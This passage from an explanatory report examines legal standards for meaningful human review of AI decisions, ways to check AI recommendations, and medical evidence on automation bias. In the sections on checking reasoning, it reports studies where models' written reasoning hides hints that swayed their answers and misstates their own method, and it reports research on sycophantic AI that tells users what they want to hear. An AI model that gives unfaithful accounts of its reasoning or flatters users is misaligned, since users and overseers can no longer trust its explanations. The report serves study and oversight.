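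National Law Review sets out three requirements for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a loan officer meets all three, the score she uses falls outside the rules, even if she nearly always follows it. Under SCHUFA, the same reliance could make the score itself a decision.

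In some cases, a business can also let consumers appeal to a person instead of offering an opt-out. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* notes that this reviewer, too, must understand the output and have authority to change the decision. As in the UK, the original decision still counts as automated even if the consumer appeals.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not determine who made a decision, and its duties will apply even if an employee makes every final decision. They start in December 2027 at the earliest. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Some measures belong in the product, and the provider may leave others to the deployer.

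The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations. They must be free to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and they must be able to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

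A companion provision, Article 26, obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article guarantees that a reviewer will catch mistakes. An officer may approve everything even if the provider has warned her about automation bias and given her a working override button. But under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, whether or not a person signed the decision.

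The first row of the table draws on guidance from British and European regulators because Article 22 of the GDPR does not describe a competent reviewer. The ICO summarised that guidance in 2019, when the article still applied in the UK.

| Regime | Competence | Information | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Able to weigh up and interpret the recommendation | The recommendation and the relevant data | Authority to go against the recommendation |
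| UK, Article 22A | Trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it before it takes effect |
| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understands the system's abilities and limits, and is aware of automation bias | What is needed to monitor the system and interpret its output | Able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |

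### A letter without a decision

People in Europe gain rights by showing that no human really took part in a decision, but an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, lost his case in the Federal Court of Australia for that reason (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and then keyed some information into a computer template, which generated a letter. It stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this "payout figure" included interest. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out.

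Pintarich borrowed money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part. Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the matter. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally read as accepting the lump sum as full payment of his debt, but he lost by two to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the majority thought a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met only the second requirement, because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

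Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions generally involve a mental process but thought this was becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority to cancel the interest, was handling Pintarich's request and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought this was no different from Celantano dictating a letter, receiving a wrongly typed version and signing it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to its officer's private intentions, people would be unable to rely on official correspondence.

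The majority acknowledged some possible unfairness but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this, and his doubt seems more justified now that agencies can generate letters with AI. The majority's approach protects public money from an error that no official intended. But taken literally, requiring a mental process could also mean that a fully automated refusal involves no "decision" to challenge, unless a statute treats the computer's output as the agency's own, as some Australian statutes already do. Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

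### An officer who agrees 99 times in 100

In a hypothetical case, a recruitment officer's employer uses an AI tool to recommend which applicants to reject and which to interview. She accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations and spends less than a minute on each. All four regimes can cover hiring, so they can be compared on the same facts.

The officer's 99% approval rate could reflect perfect review or many missed mistakes, depending on how often the tool is wrong. If it is wrong once in every 100 cases and she corrects each mistake, she will agree with it 99% of the time. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are mistaken, and she changes only ten, so at least 40 mistakes get through. An investigator therefore needs an estimate of the tool's error rate that does not depend on her approvals, for example from specialists who reassess a sample of applications without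 seeing the recommendations. Planting known errors among her cases, as some experiments on human review do, would test her more directly. The time she spends per case is also ambiguous, because a minute is long enough to see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but hardly long enough to weigh a CV and six written answers.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the most useful figure is how often a negative recommendation leads to a rejection. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 20 of 1,000 applicants and the officer overrules ten of those recommendations. She agrees with the tool 99% of the time, but only half of its negative recommendations take effect, which is far from the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. If nearly all negative recommendations take effect, the tool probably plays a determining role, however accurate it is. A court would also need to know who produces the recommendations.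 SCHUFA calculated scores and supplied them to other companies. If the employer runs the tool itself, it should be able to explain the logic, so the Court's argument about a gap in protection is weaker. The main question would then be whether the officer's own decision rests solely on the tool's output.

For the UK test, an investigator would have to look at individual applications, checking such things as whether the officer opened the applicant's answers, what her training covered, and whether she could change the result before the rejection went out. Ten careful reversals would not count as a review of the 990 results she approved after looking only at a score. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*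 (2019) notes that these reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. A rejection that nobody assessed would still be automated even if it was correct. The tool's accuracy matters only indirectly, because it could explain why an officer who did assess each case so rarely disagreed.

California's definition does not require a minimum review time or rate of disagreement. The employer would have to show that the officer understood the output, analysed it alongside other relevant information, and had authority to change the result. Logs of the documents she opened would be better evidence than a job description listing her as the decision-maker. If she looked only at the recommendation, the tool would count as automated decisionmaking technology. The employer would then have to notify applicants, give them access to information and, unless an exception for hiring or human appeals applied,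 let them opt out.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the approval rate is a reason to examine how the employer and the provider have arranged the work. An investigator would want to know whether the screen shows the evidence behind a recommendation, whether the officer can easily reverse it, whether anyone monitors the tool for errors, and who set the pace. At one minute per application, the officer would handle 480 in an eight-hour day. If the employer requires that number, she may have the authority to disagree with the tool but no time to work out when she should, which would suggest that the employer has not given her the support that Article 26 requires. If she chose the pace herself and most cases are simple, the same figures would be much weaker evidence of a breach.

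## Can the reasons behind a recommendation be checked?

A reviewer who takes a real part in a decision needs to look at the reasons for it, and an AI system will supply reasons on request. Suppose the bank's app tells the borrower from the mortgage example that she should refinance. It links to her contract, states that early repayment carries a 2% charge, and adds that switching would cost £5,000 and save her £6,000 over three years. Someone can check four separate things:

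- Whether the cited source exists. The link should open a real contract.
- Whether the source supports the statement. The contract should set the charge at 2% for her loan, on today's date.
- Whether the conclusion follows. She ends up £1,000 ahead, but only if she keeps the house for the full three years.
- Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. The system may have favoured the new loan because the bank's instructions promote it, or because she had said she liked the idea.

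The borrower could do the first three checks herself with the contract and a calculator. The fourth concerns what happened inside the system. Advice that fails only this check may still be good, because her £1,000 does not depend on why the system recommended switching. The bank and its regulator have more reason to care about the fourth check, since they need to know how the system will treat future customers.

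### Do the sources exist, and do they support the claim?

The best-known failures are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI "hallucinations", or false output presented as fact, including 1,264 from 2026. Wider use and closer scrutiny probably explain part of the increase, so the count doesn't measure how often AI systems make these errors. Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, because a search for them finds nothing.

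A real source that does not support the claim takes longer to detect than an invented one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Stanford University, tested three commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents and then write an answer. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the results, and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or right but cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in that the links led to real documents. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*,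 for the opposite of what the Court had held.

Those products have since changed, but newer measurements still find working links that don't support the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Support fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

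The scoring method may have lowered these figures, because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises another benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. A bank therefore cannot apply a single rate from this literature to its own adviser, which may search a few contracts rather than the whole web.

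A low error rate per claim can also understate the risk to a customer who acts on a whole answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems built for research. In the best system's answers about the GDPR, only about 1.5% of claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence. But an answer contained about 18 claims on average, and one answer in five had at least one such claim.

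A claim can also be false even when its source supports it. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, examined the AI summaries that Google showed for some 3,500 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements. One summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of its cited pages gave that advice. Yet summaries with better-supported statements did not score higher against criteria written by doctors. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found, however, that individual claims with support in the search results were more factual than those without. The two results are compatible, because an answer can consist of well-sourced claims and still leave out what a doctor would consider essential.

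Part of the explanation may lie in how models attach citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced this process inside one model and found that whether the model added a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. The link beside the 2% charge may therefore point to a document that was not used to produce the figure. Even a correct quotation can come from the wrong document. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal citation is reliable only if the authority applies in the relevant place, on the relevant date and before the relevant court. A superseded version of the borrower's mortgage terms would fail that test even if the app quoted it accurately.

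### Does the conclusion follow?

The app's figures are correct, but its conclusion depends on an assumption that the app did not state. The borrower needs two and a half years to recover the £5,000. If she will either stay for three years or sell after eighteen months, as in the earlier example, switching saves her money on average only when the chance of staying is above two-thirds. Writing out this calculation shows a reviewer that the decision depends on how likely she is to move, a question the app's own explanation would not have prompted.

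Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for redoing the calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change. Models can also work out the right result and then give a different final answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on simple questions, examined 132 failures on easy text procedures, most of them by small models, and found this in 42.

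### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether it really is such a record. Young, who later adapted the experiment for other models, describes its design and results in *Lie to Me* (2026).

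The experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. The Anthropic team used six kinds of hint: it attributed the answer to an expert, told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, marked the option with a visual pattern, put the answer in the question's metadata, put it in a description of the grading system, or presented it as obtained through unauthorised access. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenters infer that the hint influenced it. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint as a reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning gave other grounds for the new answer.

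Both models are now old, and disclosure rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer, and recorded 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer. The models disclosed the hint in about 70% of these cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 75% of the time, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. A second method of classifying the same cases gave a higher overall average of 83%.

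The differences between hints are more useful to a bank than the averages. The models disclosed 79% of hints that came from unauthorised access, but only 54% of those from a professor and 36% of those about their own earlier answer. A mortgage adviser is far more likely to meet the last two kinds of influence, for example when a customer mentions what her brother thinks or returns to a recommendation from last week. Young also found keywords related to the hints in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Keyword matching is crude, but the gap is large, and a customer may see only the final answer.

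A model's description of its method can be wrong as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with other features that handled the addition. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next.

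Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments set too strict a standard. Any short text leaves out most of a large computation, so an explanation that omits a hint may still describe part of what happened. They took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the texts had some influence on the answers. When they sampled 16 explanations from one model, the chance that at least one would mention a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. For hints in metadata, extra samples made little difference. Most of their tests used small models, and a customer normally gets only one explanation.

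Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual written steps affect a model's final answer. They had small models continue a solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often each set reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, a remark about a possible error in the position of a point raised the share of continuations reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier remark in almost the same words had no effect. Nearly every solution to a hard competition problem contained at least one step that mattered. Fewer solutions to easy problems did, probably because the model could already reach the answer without the text. AI judges that read the solutions were poor at identifying the important steps.

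Written reasoning is therefore informative, particularly on hard problems, but a reader cannot tell from the text which parts to trust. If the app's reasoning mentions an instruction to promote the new loan, the bank should investigate, but if it does not, the bank has learned little. For the same reason, an explanation that the model writes on request may not meet the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The FDA's criterion, that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, is easier to meet in this respect because studies and patient data can provide that basis without any account of the model's internal process.

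### Would the system give the same advice again?

Kelly and colleagues tested consistency with 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each model six times on every question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

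A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time, so asking it again would have corrected almost none of its errors.

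If an adviser as accurate as these models gave one answer to each of 1,000 customers, about 30 would get a wrong answer, based on the single-try rate of 97%. The 86% figure is closer to the chance that 16 customers in nearly identical circumstances would all get the right answer, so it is a better measure of equal treatment than of the total number of errors. Who gets bad advice also depends on how the model fails. If it fails at random, two customers with the same facts may get different advice. A consistent failure may give everyone with a certain kind of document the same bad advice, and asking again will seem to confirm it.

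These percentages are not estimates for mortgage advice. The researchers selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure. Every question in the test had a correct answer, whereas the answer to the borrower's question depends on a forecast. If one run puts her chance of staying at 70% and the next at 65%, she will get opposite advice, although neither forecast is clearly a mistake.

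### Does the advice depend on what the customer wants to hear?

The borrower's wording can also change the answer. Some of this influence is legitimate, because an adviser should recommend differently to someone who could not afford to lose £2,000. But her enthusiasm for a lower rate is not evidence that she will stay in the house. If it raises the system's forecast, that is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships, in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

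In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether such advice pushes users further in the direction they already lean. Their preregistered experiment covered 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI's advice was sycophantic, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, contrary to what experts had predicted. This effect weakened when the researchers made the advice more sycophantic. They suggest that people allow for the usual amount of flattery but still respond to any extra. The result is reassuring about polarisation, but closer agreement doesn't make a decision right, since two borrowers who started with opposite views could both settle on a bad loan.

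Sycophancy may also affect whom people ask for advice. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and everyday habits. People generally preferred advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small, and it came mainly from feeling understood, not from greater certainty. If the borrower were affected in this way, she might miss a conversation with a friend who knows that she has applied for a job in another town.

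### What a reviewer can use instead

A reviewer at the bank can start with the sources that would change the recommendation if they were wrong. The early repayment charge accounts for £4,000 of the £5,000 cost, so the reviewer should read that clause in the loan contract, including any exceptions. The reviewer can check a sentence about the general advantages of fixed rates later. If the app gives no source for a figure that matters, the reviewer has to find one or treat the figure as unknown.

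The next step is to recalculate from the bank's records, not from the numbers in the app's answer. An ordinary spreadsheet can work out the saving, the cost and the break-even date, and will give the same result every time. A second language model's review of the first one's reasoning is weaker evidence, because the judges in Du and colleagues' study were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

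A reviewer can test what a recommendation depends on by changing the inputs, without relying on the system's own explanation. If the reviewer changes the expected stay from three years to eighteen months, the advice should reverse. If the reviewer changes only the borrower's name, or adds that she is keen to switch, the forecast and the costs should stay the same. The reviewer can also ask opposite questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and produced a different argument each time. A system that answers yes to both "should I switch?" and "should I keep my present loan?" is not deciding on the merits. Because answers vary from run to run, the reviewer needs to run each version several times before attributing a difference to the changed input. These tests can also show how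 different data would have altered the result, which is the kind of explanation the Court suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. They will not reveal an influence that nobody thinks to test.

Past accuracy on similar cases is the best evidence of how often the system is wrong, but it takes time to collect. If a bank checks 300 recommendations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Published studies are only a partial substitute. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, cover different tasks, and describe particular tools at one moment. By the time the bank knows whether its own forecasts were right, it will probably have replaced the model. It can check much sooner whether the app quoted the right repayment charge and whether the settlement figure matched, and it should repeat those checks whenever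 the provider updates the system.

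## Do people catch bad recommendations?

Laws that require human review depend on people checking a system's recommendations and catching the bad ones. The best tests of whether people do this come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. A loan officer's decision seldom has a known correct answer, so the medical results show what can go wrong at a bank but not how often.

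Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which reviewers follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the system did not flag. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

### Following, overlooking and ignoring

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, which was actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible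 to bad advice, but not how often it misleads them at work, because clinical products make far fewer mistakes and no patient's health was at stake.

Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no bad advice to question. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. They apparently took an unmarked scan as reassurance. The study was small and contained many more AI errors than a normal day's work.

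Clinicians were accepting wrong advice from machines before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites research on machines that interpret heart traces. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But one AI system can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

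Some people distrust software even when it is better than they are. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if it had outperformed a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". Doctors may also give their own reading too much weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the output less weight than it deserved.

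A bank that sternly warns its officers about automation bias could therefore make their decisions worse. It needs them to disagree with the system when the system is wrong, which is a harder skill than general scepticism.

### Bainbridge's irony

In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation," the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft find this skill hard to keep. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations that nobody foresaw. Taking over in such a situation requires more skill than usual, but the operator gets little practice because the machine does the routine work. She also has to watch for faults that hardly ever occur, which people cannot do attentively for long. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely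 need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

A loan officer who reads twenty applications a day learns what an altered payslip looks like. If a tool reads the applications and she only confirms its recommendations, she gets less of the experience she needs to catch the tool's mistakes.

### Are people and AI better together?

The largest comparison of people, AI and the two combined is now mainly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to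 large effect), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, a small effect).

The outcome depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

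Combinations of people and AI also did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, than on creative tasks such as writing. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, as in most legal schemes for human review. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave each part to the person or the AI. Their average result was positive, but there were too few to draw a conclusion.

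These experiments predate nearly all the language models in use today, but later medical trials have found much the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a 2025 trial on patient care and a 2026 trial on diagnosis. In both, doctors with a language model did better than doctors without one, but not reliably better than the model alone. If models continue to improve faster than their reviewers, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and the case for review as a way to increase average accuracy will weaken. This does not affect other reasons for having a person decide, such as giving an applicant someone to argue with.

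### Doctors with a language model

An early trial made this problem widely known. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis, without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

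The comparison favoured the model in some ways. A researcher had refined its instructions over several rounds, while 28% of the doctors had used such a model at most once. The cases were also already written up, so nobody had to examine a patient or decide what to ask. Even so, the doctors had access to better answers than their own and gained almost nothing from them. The trial did not measure why, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that conflicted with their first impression.

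*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered the original recommendations, and the other was offered versions with errors inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The average score was 84.9% in the group offered the original recommendations and 73.3% in the group offered the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

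No group in that trial worked without AI. Doctors in the flawed-advice group received bad advice instead of good advice on three cases, so the trial can't separate the effect of receiving bad advice from the effect of losing good advice. It shows that a doctor's accuracy depends on the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that these doctors would have done better without AI.

A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The advice clearly helped on these questions, but a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would not see that some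 doctors had given up correct answers.

### An assistant that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, the usual roles are reversed: the clinician decides and the AI reviews. The clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, a language model checks it in the background and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open or ignore, or red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing.

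*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the clinical notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for about every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But the reviewers could judge only what the clinicians wrote down, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write better notes. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which supplied the model.

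*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later and more rigorous trial, randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. Notes, recorded diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one.

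In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these responses clinically unjustified. Rejecting good advice was therefore a bigger problem at Penda than following bad advice.

The timing of the advice may explain the difference from Pakistan. The doctors there were looking for an answer, whereas a red alert contradicts something the clinician has already written. While developing the tool, Penda found that clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient before a warning appeared and disliked having to retract them, so it moved the checks earlier. A bank can expect the same reluctance if it shows its officer a warning after she has phoned the applicant.

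### Does unaided skill decline?

The most direct test of Bainbridge's prediction about lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The study compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

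This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors did no better or worse after the AI period than before it. Experienced doctors' results hardly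 changed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline over three years, but the study covered a single centre and the research team included the tool's developers.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. Among experienced doctors, the detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Loss of skill therefore seems a plausible but unconfirmed risk. A hospital can check for it by scheduling some procedures without AI, and a bank could have its officers decide a few applications each month without seeing the tool's recommendation.

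### Why a better system can be harder to review

As a system improves, its errors become rarer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 observations from a trial of an AI model, or about one in 44. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day would see an error almost daily. If the model were wrong once in 1,000 cases, she would go five weeks on average between errors, and each correct answer would give her more reason to trust the next. Dratsch and colleagues built up their radiologists' trust with only ten correct answers.

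Review can still be useful when errors are rare. In the lung trial, the pathologists adopted the model's error to the patient's detriment in only 12 of the 120 cases, by the researchers' strict definition. They had the tissue image and could check a prediction against it. Results were much worse in the mammogram experiment, where errors were frequent. But the tasks are too different to isolate the effect of rare errors, which would require a trial that varied only the error rate.

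The errors that remain also tend to be more plausible, because better systems and providers' automatic checks remove invented sources and impossible numbers first. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer, then looked at cases in which the doctor had been right and the AI wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support, but these limitations probably don't explain the whole gap.

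Citations did help the same doctors when the AI was right. The doctors corrected 76.9% of their mistakes when a source seemed to support the AI's answer, compared with 34% when none did. Removing the sources would therefore be a mistake, even though the most dangerous wrong answers also come with sources that seem to support them.

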